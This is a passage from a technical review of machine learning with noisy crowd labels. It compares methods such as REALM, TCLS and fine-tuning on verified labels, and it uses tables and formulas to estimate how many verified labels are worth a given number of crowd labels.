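The fourth column shows the earlier methods without verified labels, and the fifth shows them with verified labels used only to fine-tune the finished classifier. On the hardest set, fine-tuning gained 0.1 points, while using the same 1,000 images throughout training gained 3.3. On LabelMe, fine-tuning gained 0.9 points and using verified labels throughout gained 2.1, or about 14 and 33 of the 1,608 test images. The bird labels were already good, which left little to correct.

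Without calibration, the classifier and the combined annotator answers both fit the mistakes in the hardest set. The method also did worse when the verified set was very small, so its advantage depends on having enough verified items to judge the classifier's confidence. Judging confidence is a simpler task than training a classifier on those items.

However, calibration cannot stop the classifier from relying on the same cue as the annotators. The formula assumes that the classifier and the annotators make independent mistakes, but the classifier learned from those annotators' labels. If it has learned the swear-word rule, calibration can lower its confidence from 95% to the correct 80%, but it does so equally for comments where the rule is right and comments where it is wrong. The formula then counts the rule once more, in addition to the votes of every annotator who follows it.

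### Annotators who copy each other

Li and colleagues also simulated annotators whose answers depended on each other. Each of four sets had five annotators who labelled every image. Some copied another annotator, while others were right exactly when another was right, or exactly when another was wrong. For these sets, the researchers built a second version of their method, TCLS, in which a small neural network that takes all five answers as input replaces the formula that treats the annotators as independent.

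| Set | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Best earlier method with verified labels | Trustable Co-label Learning | TCLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 | 84.9 | 90.6 |
| 2 | 58.7 | 46.5 | 86.5 | 87.4 | 93.1 |
| 3 | 84.3 | 82.1 | 84.8 | 83.7 | 93.1 |
| 4 | 85.3 | 86.2 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 91.6 |

The original version lost almost all of its advantage here and did worse than majority vote on the third set. TCLS beat the best earlier method by four to nine points.

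But the dependence between annotators in these sets is unusually helpful. In the second set, one annotator is right 55% of the time, a "supporter" is right on exactly the same images, and an "opponent" is right on all the others. If the first annotator and the supporter agree, their answer is almost certainly correct. If they disagree, the opponent is correct. This rule alone would label 95% of the images correctly. When real annotators make the same mistake because they follow the same cue, no particular annotator can be relied on to have the right answer, so TCLS might gain much less from their dependence.

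The same experiments tested whether pseudo-labels or confusion matrices should start from the verified items instead of majority vote. For the four earlier methods tested, the change was mostly within half a point in either direction, although one method lost 11 points on the third set. Trustable Co-label Learning gained three points on the second set and lost 0.6 on the first. Before the final retraining, TCLS reached accuracies of 93.0% and 92.9% on the second set with the two starting points. As with EM, starting from verified labels seldom matters when majority vote is already a reasonable starting point.

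Starting from verified labels mattered more on SocialEvent, a dataset of 470,000 social media events, each marked as normal or abnormal by 25 automatic sources. Many of these sources were less accurate than calling every event normal, and methods without verified labels failed. Li and colleagues had 300 verified events. They measured the chance that a classifier ranks a random abnormal event above a random normal one, which is 50% for guessing. Before the final retraining, TCLS scored 66.1% when it started from verified labels and 63.4% when it started from majority vote. The finished classifier reached 75.2%, but an older method that used the 300 events both as a starting point and for fine-tuning reached 73.8%, so most of the benefit was available without the more complicated procedure.

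### Correcting labels without verified ones

Verified labels are not always necessary to correct a class-level bias. In *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) jointly train one classifier and a confusion matrix for each annotator, using only crowd labels. This is difficult because many combinations of classifier and matrices fit the labels equally well. For example, the hesitant annotators' labels are consistent with a perfect classifier and annotators who miss 60% of abuse, but also with perfect annotators if most of the comments assumed to be abusive are harmless.

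Tanno and colleagues start by assuming that every annotator is perfect, then add a penalty to the loss that grows with each annotator's estimated accuracy. The penalty pushes these estimates as low as they can go while still fitting the labels, and leaves the classifier as accurate as possible. Tanno and colleagues prove that the lowest estimates that fit the labels are the true ones if, averaged over the annotators, each label is more likely for items of its own class than for items of any other class.

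The hesitant annotators meet this condition. They apply the label "abusive" to 40% of abusive comments and 5% of harmless ones, and "harmless" to 95% of harmless comments and 60% of abusive ones. In theory, the method could correct their bias without any verified comments, if the classifier can tell abusive comments from harmless ones. If the annotators also called 60% of harmless comments abusive, the condition would fail. Verified labels would then be essential, which is why Gold Loss Correction had such a large advantage on flipped labels.

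In tests on handwritten digits, five simulated annotators each confused every class with one other class. The condition held when the annotators were right 30% of the time on average and failed at 25%, where every method's accuracy dropped steeply. On CIFAR-10, with four annotators who were right 45% of the time and only one label per image, the method reached 77.7% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for ordinary training. It still reached 76.3% without the penalty, so most of the gain came from learning the classifier and the matrices together.

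Other methods replace the verified items with items that look reliable. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) selects a subset automatically, trains a model on it and uses the model's predictions to estimate the matrix. If the selected labels contain the crowd's shared mistakes, the matrix will probably not reflect them.

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, apply joint learning to the fine-tuning of language models. They give each annotator $j$ a single number $\beta_j$ between 0 and 1 and model the annotator's label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

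$$\Pr(x_{ij}=k)=\beta_j\,P_\theta(k\mid i)+\frac{1-\beta_j}{K}$$

Training adjusts the language model and the numbers $\beta_j$ together. If an annotator's labels rarely fit what the model has learned from the other annotators, $\beta_j$ falls and those labels lose influence.

The researchers tested REALM on four sets of real crowd labels. For each set, they chose equal numbers of the annotators who agreed most and least with the known answers, so annotator quality varied more than in an ordinary crowd. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a language model with 250 million parameters, trained on all the labels.

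| Dataset | Every label counted equally | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks on Wikipedia | 84.6 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| Toxic comments on Wikipedia | 70.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| Film reviews | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| Emotions on Reddit | 61.3 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 |

REALM was best on the three datasets where annotators differed widely in quality. On the Reddit dataset, where annotators were trained and about equally good, the method made no difference. With one label per comment, majority vote and Dawid-Skene cannot compare annotators, but REALM still raised accuracy on personal attacks from 84.7% to 92.4%.

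However, a single number per annotator cannot describe the hesitant annotators, who call abusive comments abusive only 40% of the time. For any positive $\beta_j$, the formula can produce 40% only if the model gives the comment a higher probability of being harmless than abusive. REALM would therefore learn their bias. Gold Loss Correction can remove this bias, and the method of Tanno and colleagues could in theory.

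Some of REALM's success may also come from knowledge the language model already had. In one simulation, three annotators answered two-choice questions about everyday physics. One was right 90% of the time and the other two were wrong 90% of the time. A model trained only to fit these labels would do best by reversing every answer, because it would then agree with two of the three annotators. Yet Ghiasvand and colleagues report 76.5% accuracy for REALM with their largest model and 26.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. The model's existing knowledge probably identified the reliable annotator, much as verified labels would. With a smaller model, REALM's accuracy fell from 65% to 44% when the number of bad annotators rose from two to nine. The largest model had only 780 million parameters, and the researchers have not tested whether the gains continue in today's much larger ones.

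A project can also use verified labels from other tasks. In *Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators*, Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2025) take tasks with clean labels, add simulated annotators' mistakes and run EM on the noisy labels. They train a neural network so that the classifier EM produces is as accurate as possible on the clean labels. The trained network can then be used on a new task that has only a few crowd labels and no verified ones. If the same cue misleads several annotators on the new task, how well the method corrects their mistakes will depend on whether the simulated annotators also shared a misleading cue.

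## Is it better to train on noisy labels first and fine-tune on verified ones?

A project can train a classifier on the noisy labels without repairing them, then fine-tune it on the verified ones. On CIFAR-10 and LabelMe, fine-tuning added less than one point to the best earlier methods. It has worked much better on text, where the classifier usually starts from a language model pre-trained on other text.

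Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, tested this approach on eight English datasets. Six are for classification tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic, judging film reviews or naming the relation between a chemical and a protein. The other two are for marking the names of people, places and organisations in sentences. The annotators were mostly hand-written rules, such as one that labels a film review positive if it contains "beautiful" or "talented". In the six classification tasks, the majority vote of the rules was right on 55% to 81% of items.

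All the classifiers started from RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model that is very small by today's standards. The researchers compared five ways of training it on noisy labels. The simplest treats the labels as correct. L2R gives each item a weight and MLC changes the labels, and both learn how by checking which changes reduce errors on verified items. BOND and COSINE use self-training, in which a classifier trained on the noisy labels relabels the data and a new classifier learns from the labels the first was most confident about.

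### Training or validation?

Methods like these were developed with the help of verified labels, even though they seem to need only noisy ones. Their developers used a validation set of verified items, often thousands of them, to choose settings such as the learning rate and when to stop training. The stopping point matters because a neural network that trains too long on wrong labels learns to reproduce them.

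Zhu and colleagues first ignored the noisy labels and trained RoBERTa on the validation sets, which had between 178 and 12,000 items. This beat six more elaborate methods in all but one case.

They then tested the five methods without verified validation labels. When they chose the settings that agreed best with the rules' labels, the classifiers were barely more accurate than the rules, and no better than classifiers with randomly chosen settings. With verified validation labels, all five methods clearly beat the rules. Much of the methods' apparent success at overcoming noise therefore depended on the verified items.

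Choosing settings takes few verified items. The benefit usually levelled off at about 30 per class, or 200 sentences for the name-marking tasks. But Zhu and colleagues found that training on the same items soon became more useful than using them to choose settings. They compared COSINE, one of the best methods, with several kinds of direct fine-tuning on the same number of verified items.

With fewer than five verified items per class, COSINE did better than LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. With ten, LoRA was ahead on three of the four text classification datasets. On the fourth, news topics, COSINE still beat LoRA by about one point at 20 items per class, although another light form of fine-tuning beat COSINE. On the two relation tasks, LoRA needed 10 to 20 items per class to overtake COSINE.

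For marking names, 50 verified sentences were enough on one dataset, but the other, OntoNotes, needed 400. OntoNotes has 18 kinds of names, and one sentence can contain several, so labeling 400 sentences takes more work than assigning 400 class labels. But 400 is only 0.3% of the number of noisy sentences COSINE trained on.

### Noisy labels first, verified labels second

Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers on noisy labels with the plain method, COSINE and L2R, using verified items to choose the settings. They then continued training each classifier on the same verified items. The plain method gained the most from this second stage and ended up matching or beating the other two. It was also much faster. On the news articles, the first stage took 0.2 hours with the plain method, 0.6 with COSINE and 2.0 with L2R.

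The researchers also tried adding the verified items to the noisy training set, and filling half of every training batch with verified items. Both did worse than fine-tuning afterwards in most cases, sometimes by a wide margin. If 100 verified film reviews were added to 20,000 noisy ones, they would make up only half a per cent of the training data, the same dilution that weakens clamping in EM. Filling half of each batch with verified items avoids this dilution, but the noisy labels still influence the classifier until the end of training.

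Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, reran the comparison on the six classification datasets. The table gives their accuracy results in per cent. For the "noisy only" columns, they used the verified items to decide when to stop training.

| Dataset | 5 per class: verified only | Noisy only | Noisy, then verified | 50 per class: verified only | Noisy only | Noisy, then verified |
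|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 76.9 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 87.5 | 85.9 | 87.1 |
| Business reviews | 76.7 | 84.3 | 91.5 | 94.7 | 86.8 | 94.3 |
| Film reviews | 63.0 | 81.9 | 79.4 | 86.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| Question types | 60.3 | 66.2 | 81.5 | 91.1 | 67.8 | 91.0 |
| Chemical relations | 42.0 | 51.8 | 57.3 | 70.7 | 58.3 | 73.7 |
| Word relations* | 74.7 | 83.6 | 86.8 | 85.5 | 83.7 | 91.6 |

*This dataset has only about 20 verified items per class, so the last three columns use fewer than 50.

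With five verified items per class, training on the noisy labels first improved results by 5 to 21 points over training on the verified items alone. With 50 per class, it made almost no difference on three datasets and added two or three points on two others. In the original experiments, the gain at that size was below 1% on six of the eight datasets.

Fine-tuning can also make a classifier worse. On the news topics, fine-tuning on 20 verified articles lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 82.0%. When the noisy labels have already produced a good classifier and only a handful of items are verified, using those items to decide when to stop training can be safer than fine-tuning on them.

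### Tasks with many classes

Zhang and colleagues argue that these datasets are too easy to show the value of noisy labels, because most have few classes and need no special knowledge. They assembled a harder benchmark and measured how many verified labels are needed before training on them alone matches the best use of the noisy labels. The number was below 200 on four of the six older datasets, but above 1,000 for bank customers' queries and Amazon reviews.

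The next table compares accuracy in per cent at the smallest and largest verified sets they tried, except for voice commands, where the larger set is half the maximum. The number per class is an average.

| Task | Classes | Verified labels | Per class | Verified only | Noisy, then verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank queries | 77 | about 62 | 0.8 | 23.6 | 56.5 |
| Bank queries | 77 | 1,000 | 13 | 84.9 | 86.5 |
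| Voice commands | 18 | 127 | 7 | 75.3 | 81.1 |
| Voice commands | 18 | 1,016 | 56 | 88.3 | 88.2 |
| Chemical relations, better rules | 10 | 100 | 10 | 50.4 | 62.5 |
| Chemical relations, better rules | 10 | 1,607 | 161 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 31 | about 363 | 12 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 31 | 5,805 | 187 | 79.0 | 79.2 |

Counting labels per class removes much of the conflict with the earlier study. A thousand verified labels for 77 kinds of bank query are only 13 per class, and at that point the noisy labels add 1.6 points. Noisy labels can also keep helping until there are many verified labels, yet add very little by then. On the Amazon reviews, they added 2.5 points at 363 verified labels and 0.2 at 5,805.

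Rare classes are the clearest exception. In a dataset of sentences from terms of service, more than 90% of the sentences are fair, and the rest fall into eight classes of unfair term. A verified sample of 200 sentences with the same proportions would contain fewer than 20 unfair ones. The classifier trained only on 200 verified sentences had an average F1 score of 35% across the classes, compared with 58% when it trained on noisy labels first. Accuracy was about 91% for both, because labeling every sentence fair is usually right. The noisy labels came from rules written by a law student, which could find examples of unfair terms that a small random sample misses.

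Better rules also help. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote the rules for the chemical relations with advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience, the majority vote's precision rose from 55% to 63%, and the crossover for the F1 score rose from about 800 verified labels to about 1,600.

The method of combining the rules' answers mattered much less. With 100 verified labels on the same task, the fine-tuned classifier got 62.5% right if its noisy labels came from majority vote and 61.0% if they came from Dawid-Skene. With 1,607 verified labels, it got 82.0% right with either method.

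Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that their study covered only English and that simple rules produced most of its noisy labels. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed the language limitation by translating Chinese and Japanese voice commands into English and applying the English rules. The crossover was above 1,000 verified labels in both languages. But their noisy labels still came from rules, and people or language models may make mistakes to which a classifier is less robust.

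### Why the second stage works

A classifier can become more accurate than the labels it learns from if the correct pattern is easier to learn than the mistakes. Zhu and colleagues tested whether pre-training makes this possible by training three versions of RoBERTa on the noisy labels. One had been pre-trained on one million words, another on ten million, and the standard version on thousands of times more text.

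The version with the least pre-training fitted the noisy labels faster than the true ones and struggled to beat the rules at any point. Early in training, the standard version's predictions were closer to the true labels than to the noisy labels it was learning from. Later they drifted towards the noisy labels, which is why the stopping point is so important.

The film reviews suggest how this could happen. A rule can only match a word such as "beautiful", but a pre-trained model already represents many kinds of praise in similar ways. It can therefore learn that praise means a positive review before it learns the rule's mistakes. Pre-training protects against shallow mistakes like these, but it would give less protection if annotators shared a prejudice against a dialect, because the model may already represent that dialect as clearly as it represents praise.

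To test how fine-tuning on verified items corrects the remaining errors, the researchers kept the number of verified items fixed and varied the agreement ratio, which is the share of those items whose noisy label is correct. Accuracy was best at a ratio of around 50% and fell substantially above 70%. Even a ratio of zero worked fairly well on most datasets, though not on question types. Fine-tuning therefore depends heavily on verified items that contradict the noisy labels.

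The swear-word cue from the ten-annotator example shows why a ratio near 50% might be best. Suppose the noisy labels follow the cue exactly. If they match the verified labels on 80% of the verified comments, the cue is still right 80% of the time in the second stage, so the classifier is likely to keep using it. At 50% in both classes, the cue contains no information about the true label, and the classifier has to use other features. At zero, every verified comment with a swear word is harmless and every one without is not, so the classifier could learn the opposite rule.

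A random sample contains few contradictions if most of the noisy labels are correct. The table shows how many to expect.

| Noisy labels that are wrong | Agreement ratio | Contradictions in 50 verified items | Verified items needed for 25 contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 2.5 | 500 |
| 20% | 80% | 10 | 125 |
| 30% | 70% | 15 | 83 |
| 45% | 55% | 22.5 | 56 |

The rules that Zhu and colleagues studied were wrong often enough that a random sample of verified labels would include many that contradicted them. A good crowd, by contrast, may be wrong on only 5% of items. If all of those mistakes come from one shared bias, a random sample of 50 verified items would usually include only two or three of them. The other 47 or 48 items contain no evidence against the bias, and fine-tuning on them may reinforce it.

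Even a low agreement ratio can be misleading if other mistakes are more common than the bias. For example, 20% of the crowd labels might be wrong, with the shared bias causing only a quarter of those errors. Among 50 verified items, about ten would then contradict the crowd labels, but only two or three of those could help correct the bias.

An organiser can find more useful contradictions by checking items on which groups of annotators disagree. A common alternative is to check the items about which the classifier is least certain. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) tested this alternative between the two training stages. With a moderate labelling budget, average accuracy was 79%, compared with 77% for random items, a difference within the variation between runs. There was no gain with larger budgets.

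Uncertainty is also a poor way to find a shared bias. A classifier that has learned the swear-word cue is just as confident when the cue is wrong, so an expert who checked only uncertain items would miss those mistakes.

### When some classes have few verified items

Fine-tuning on verified labels can help common classes and harm rare ones. Veit, Alldrin and colleagues (2017) found this in *Learning From Noisy Large-Scale Datasets With Minimal Supervision*, using Open Images, a collection of nine million photographs. An image classifier had given the photographs 79 million labels from 6,012 classes, and people who checked a separate sample found that about 27% of such labels were wrong.

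The researchers had about 40,000 images with verified labels, an average of about 85 verified labels per class. But the total number of labels per class in the dataset ranges from over 900,000 for "vehicle" to 70 for a model of sports car.

They first trained a network on the noisy labels, then compared several ways of using the verified ones. The table gives average precision in per cent, which measures how consistently a classifier ranks correct labels above incorrect ones. The first column of results counts every label equally, so common classes dominate, while the second gives every class the same weight.

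| Second stage | All labels together | Average over classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 61.8 |
| Verified labels only | 85.9 | 61.5 |
| One part verified, nine parts noisy | 84.8 | 61.9 |
| Cleaning the noisy labels during training | 87.7 | 62.4 |

Fine-tuning on only the verified labels raised the overall score by two points but lowered the average over classes, apparently because the network learned the few verified examples in the rarer classes too closely. Mixing in noisy labels prevented this overfitting but halved the overall gain. In the text experiments, where the classes were few or had similar numbers of verified items, mixing did worse than fine-tuning afterwards.

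The fourth method uses the verified images to train a second network that corrects labels. This network takes an image and all its noisy labels and predicts how the verified labels will differ. The main classifier then learns from the corrected labels of the millions of other images. This makes better use of the verified labels, because one correction can apply to many classes. For example, the noisy labels often described sports photographs as "team sport" whether or not they showed a team sport.

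Because this network also uses the image, it can correct mistakes that depend on the item, which a single confusion matrix cannot. Veit and colleagues found the largest gains in classes where 20% to 80% of the noisy labels were wrong. When nearly all of a class's labels were wrong, the verified set contained almost no correct examples of it. The verifiers checked only labels that the image classifier had suggested, so the results provide little evidence about objects the classifier missed.

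Training on noisy labels first can also do damage that a few verified labels may not repair. *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Robustness Under Noisy Labels* (Ahn, Ko and colleagues, 2023) trained several pre-trained image models on CIFAR-100 with random label errors. Training the whole model made images of the same class more similar in its internal representation when 10% of the labels were wrong, but mixed the classes together when 90% were wrong. The evidence comes from two-dimensional plots of ten classes, so it doesn't show at what noise level the damage starts.

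Their remedy is to train only the last layer at first, leaving the rest of the pre-trained model unchanged. They then select the items whose labels the model fits best and train the whole model on those. This method uses no verified labels and should work well when mistakes are random, but the selection may keep mistakes that most annotators share. A team with verified labels could use only the first step if it suspects that the noisy labels are very poor.

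### Choosing settings without verified labels

Verified items that a project uses for validation could have been used for training instead. Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025) therefore tested in *crowd-hpo* whether crowd labels alone are enough to choose a method's settings. They compared 13 ways of training on crowd labels across 35 variants of five human-labelled datasets. In some variants, they kept only the worst labels for each item, which made the majority vote wrong on 11% to 87% of items.

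For each method, they tried 50 combinations of settings and measured how well the resulting classifiers predicted held-out crowd labels. They used several measures, such as agreement with the majority vote and agreement with individual annotators, sometimes weighted by the annotators' estimated accuracy. They also chose settings by the best average rank across all the measures.

The combined measure was a reliable way to choose settings. Overall, settings chosen from crowd labels were only slightly worse than those chosen with true labels, while default settings did consistently poorly. On the hardest variant of the music dataset, where 87% of labels were wrong, one method had an error rate of 79.7% with default settings, 80.5% with settings chosen by majority vote, and 74.3% with settings chosen by the combined measure. Settings chosen with true labels also gave 74.3%.

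This seems to contradict the finding of Zhu and colleagues that noisy validation labels are useless. One difference is that Herde and colleagues compared the results with default settings, not with the accuracy of the noisy labels. Most of their classifiers were also small networks on top of fixed features, which limits the damage from noisy training. The kind of noise probably matters as well.

Suppose there are two classes and each validation label is right with probability $a$, regardless of the item. By the earlier formula for two independent annotators, a classifier with accuracy $p$ then agrees with the labels at a rate of

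$$(1-a)+(2a-1)\,p.$$

If $a$ is above one half, a more accurate classifier always has a higher expected agreement rate. With labels that are right 70% of the time, classifiers with accuracies of 85% and 90% would agree with 64% and 66% of them. The gap shrinks from five points to two, so it takes more labels to detect, but the ranking is still correct.

When crowd workers share a bias, validating on their labels can rank a worse classifier above a better one. If the validation labels come from the cue-followers, a classifier that copies the cue agrees with 95% of them, and a perfect classifier agrees with only 77%. On verified labels, the cue classifier would score 80% and the perfect one 100%. Even 20 random verified comments would nearly always show which is better. Crowd labels can be good enough for choosing settings when mistakes are mostly independent, but a project that suspects a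 shared bias should keep some verified items for validation.

Verified items can also guide the first stage. *Meta Self-Refinement for Robust Learning with Weak Supervision* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) builds on self-training, where a "teacher" classifier labels the data for a "student". Self-training often fails if the noise is easy to learn, because the teacher assigns high confidence to its wrong labels. In this method, a copy of the student takes one training step on the teacher's labels. The method then uses the copy's errors on verified items to adjust the teacher, and the real student learns from the adjusted teacher's confident labels.

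This method beat earlier ones by up to 11.4 percentage points in accuracy. The tests included topic classification in Yorùbá and Hausa, with 189 and 290 verified items. But the verified sets for some English datasets had thousands of items, and *Weaker Than You Think*, a later paper by three of the same researchers, showed that training directly on sets of that size usually beats elaborate methods. The comparison did not include this method, so it is unclear whether it would have been an exception.

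### Larger language models

A more capable model may need so few verified labels that training on noisy labels first becomes unnecessary. Mallen and Belrose tested this on yes-or-no versions of questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. An older language model supplied the noisy labels, 70% of which were right.

Fine-tuning Llama-3 8B on 256 or even 1,024 verified labels did not reliably bring out what the model had learned about the subjects in pre-training, but the same numbers of labels were enough to bring out most of what Llama-3 70B had learned. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten verified labels, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, and Mallen and Belrose found no case where spending part of the budget on noisy labels was better.

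The comparison does not isolate the effect of size. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o-mini to answer questions, and its fine-tuning service may use techniques that the researchers could not reproduce for Llama. The most likely reason for the result is that the model could already answer most of the questions and only had to learn from the verified labels what kind of answer to give.

That explanation would not apply to knowledge a model lacks. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label 250 items per task without any training, it did well on Amazon reviews but poorly on unfair contract terms and chemical relations. They also asked it to write labelling rules. Its rules for bank queries covered 98% of items but were right on only 62% of those, while the human-written rules covered 58% and were right on 81% of those.

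All of these models date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable, so fewer tasks probably benefit from a noisy first stage now. A project can test whether its own task does with two fine-tuning runs of a current model, one on verified labels alone and one on noisy labels followed by the verified ones, and compare the results on held-out verified items.

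## When is one more verified label worth more than many crowd labels?

A project with money left to spend can buy more crowd labels or more verified ones. The better choice is easiest to calculate when the goal is to estimate a single number. Suppose a website wants to know what share of its comments are abusive. The true share is 50%, but the annotators call harmless comments abusive more often than they call abusive comments harmless, so their estimate approaches 55% rather than 50% as they label more comments.

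If $b$ is this bias and $v$ is the variance of one yes-or-no label, the expected squared errors of the two estimates are

$$\text{crowd: } b^2+\frac{v}{N},\qquad \text{verified: } \frac{v}{n}$$

for $N$ crowd-labelled comments and $n$ verified ones chosen at random. When the share is near one half, $v$ is 0.25. The verified estimate is therefore as good as an unlimited number of crowd labels at $n=v/b^2=0.25/0.05^2=100$.

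| Crowd-labelled comments | Verified comments with the same error, if the bias is 5 points | If the bias is 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 96 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 714 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 2,494 |

With a bias of 5 points, increasing the number of crowd labels from 10,000 to a million helps about as much as adding one verified comment. With a bias of 1 point, adding crowd labels stays useful for much longer.

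Nobody knows the bias in advance, and it takes more verified comments to detect it than to match the crowd's accuracy. Suppose the crowd wrongly calls 10% of all comments abusive and another 5% harmless. The difference between the crowd label and the verified label has a variance of 0.1475 per comment, so it takes about 236 verified comments for the 5-point bias to equal two standard errors. A project with 100 verified comments could easily miss the bias, even though those 100 alone give as good an estimate as the whole crowd.

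### Using verified labels to correct a rate

The website can also combine the two sources. On the verified comments, it computes the average of the crowd label minus the verified label, then subtracts that average from the crowd's estimate. This removes the bias whatever its cause, including a habit that all annotators share. If crowd labels are unlimited, the squared error with $n$ verified comments is $0.1475/n$, so 100 verified comments are as useful as about 170 would be without crowd labels.

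Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a language model judges another model's answers and is no more accurate than that model, no correction can reduce the number of verified labels needed by more than half.

If crowd labels also cost money, the best share of items to verify depends on their price and quality. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) derive it in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*. If every item gets a crowd label at price $c$ and a random share $s$ also gets a verified label at price $C$, the best share is

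$$s=\sqrt{\frac{c}{C}\cdot\frac{M}{v-M}},$$

where $M$ is the mean squared difference between the two labels. For yes-or-no labels, this is simply the share of crowd labels that are wrong. The table applies the formula to a rate near 50%. It compares the squared error with that of spending the same budget on verified labels alone, so figures below 100% favour buying both.

| Crowd labels wrong | Share to verify, crowd label costs 1/10 | Squared error | Share to verify, crowd label costs 1/100 | Squared error |
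|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 53% | 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 26% | 77% | 8% | 50% |
| 20% | 63% | 107% | 20% | 88% |

If crowd labels cost a tenth as much as verified labels, they are not worth buying for this purpose when more than about 17% of them are wrong. If they cost a hundredth as much, the limit is about 24%. Both limits would be higher if each crowd label were a calibrated probability instead of a yes or no.

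If some items are harder than others, Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend verifying them more often, in proportion to the square root of the expected squared difference between the crowd label and the verified label. An item that the crowd gets wrong 16% of the time should have twice the chance of verification of one that it gets wrong 4% of the time. Dividing each correction by that item's chance of verification keeps the estimate unbiased. Even items on which all annotators agree need some chance of verification, or the estimate won't correct for mistakes they share.

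Another way to correct the rate is to estimate the crowd's confusion matrix from verified items, then calculate which true rate would produce the observed one. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), the corrected rate is less biased than the raw one once there are roughly $2q/(2q-1)^2$ verified items, where $q$ is the accuracy in both classes. That is about three items for an accuracy of 90%, 30 for 60% and 110 for 55%. With only three verified items, however, the estimate would be extremely noisy even if it were less biased.

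Asking annotators a different question can sometimes replace part of the verification. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) considers language models that compare two texts and may prefer a certain presentation, such as a longer text. If presentation and quality always vary together, more comparisons cannot separate their effects. The paper proposes using a few trusted labels to test any assumption about the preference, or presenting the same content in different ways so that the preference shows up in the comparisons.

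### When the model of the annotators is wrong

Labelling individual items also requires estimates of the annotators' accuracies, and these can be biased too. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* studies this for a method that infers accuracies from how often three annotators agree with each other, as in the earlier calculation for A, B and C. If $\lambda$ stands for the annotators' answers and $Y$ for the true label, the expected loss of the inferred labels is

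$$\underbrace{H(Y\mid\lambda)}_{\text{remaining uncertainty}}-\underbrace{S}_{\text{sampling noise}}+\underbrace{\sum_{(i,j)}I(\lambda_i;\lambda_j\mid Y)}_{\text{overcounted votes}}+\underbrace{\sum_i D_i}_{\text{wrong accuracies}}.$$

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the answers were combined perfectly. The second comes from chance variation in how often each combination of answers occurs, and disappears in large datasets. The third is the overcounting of dependent votes described earlier, which verified labels do not reduce. Only the last term depends on how we estimate the accuracies.

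With $m$ annotators and $n$ verified items, the last term is at most about $m/(2n)$, so it shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. With crowd labels alone, it also shrinks towards zero as the crowd labels more items, if the annotators are independent. If $d$ pairs of annotators are dependent, a bias remains however many items the crowd labels, and this bias is at most proportional to $d/m$.

The paper measures how many crowd-labelled items one verified item can replace. When the model is right, this number is roughly constant, and it stayed below five in simulations with ten annotators. When the model is wrong, the number grows with the size of the crowd-labelled dataset and with the number of dependent pairs. The website's calculation follows the same pattern. With a bias of 5 points, one verified comment replaces 11 crowd-labelled comments in a dataset of 1,000, but about 100 in a dataset of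 10,000.

Taking the median of several estimates can remove part of the bias without verified labels. In the earlier example, A, B and C were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If B and C influenced each other and agreed on 74% of items instead of 62%, the formula would estimate their accuracies as 78% for A, 92% for B and 78% for C. With more annotators, one can repeat the calculation for A with every possible pair of the others and take the median. Estimates distorted by dependent pairs tend to be extreme, so a few of them have little effect on the median.

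This correction would fail for the ten annotators who label abusive comments. The median estimate for each of the four careful annotators is 90%, which is correct, because 21 of the 36 pairs of other annotators contain at most one cue-follower. But for each cue-follower, 30 of the 36 pairs contain at least one other cue-follower and give an estimate of 95%, so the median is 95%, the same wrong answer that EM reached. The paper's proof assumes that each annotator depends on at most one other, so it does not cover a group of six with a common habit.

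The researchers also tested the method on film reviews, using rules that vote according to positive or negative words. With 40,000 reviews and no verified labels, the F1 score was 64.8% without the median correction and 68.1% with it. Estimating the rules' accuracies from true labels for all 40,000 reviews gave 71.8%. The next table compares smaller verified sets with the corrected estimate from 40,000 unverified reviews.

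| Verified reviews | Unverified only | Verified only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 68.1 | 64.7 | 67.1 |
| 80 | 68.1 | 67.7 | 68.8 |
| 120 | 68.1 | 68.9 | 69.6 |
| 200 | 68.1 | 70.0 | 70.4 |
| 400 | 68.1 | 70.8 | 71.0 |

Without the correction, 40 verified reviews were about as useful as 40,000 unverified ones, so each verified review was worth about 1,000 unverified ones. With the correction, matching the 40,000 unverified reviews took 80 to 120 verified ones, so each verified review was worth about 300 to 500 unverified ones.

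The last column uses a weighted average of the two sets of estimated accuracies. In the website example, if the size of the crowd's bias were known, the best weighted average would have a squared error of $0.25/(n+100)$, so the biased crowd estimate would be worth 100 extra verified comments. In practice, the weights must also be estimated, and with only 40 verified reviews the weighted average did worse than the unverified reviews alone. With more verified reviews, it beat the better of the two sources by 0.2 to 0.7 points.

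### Spending a fixed budget on a classifier

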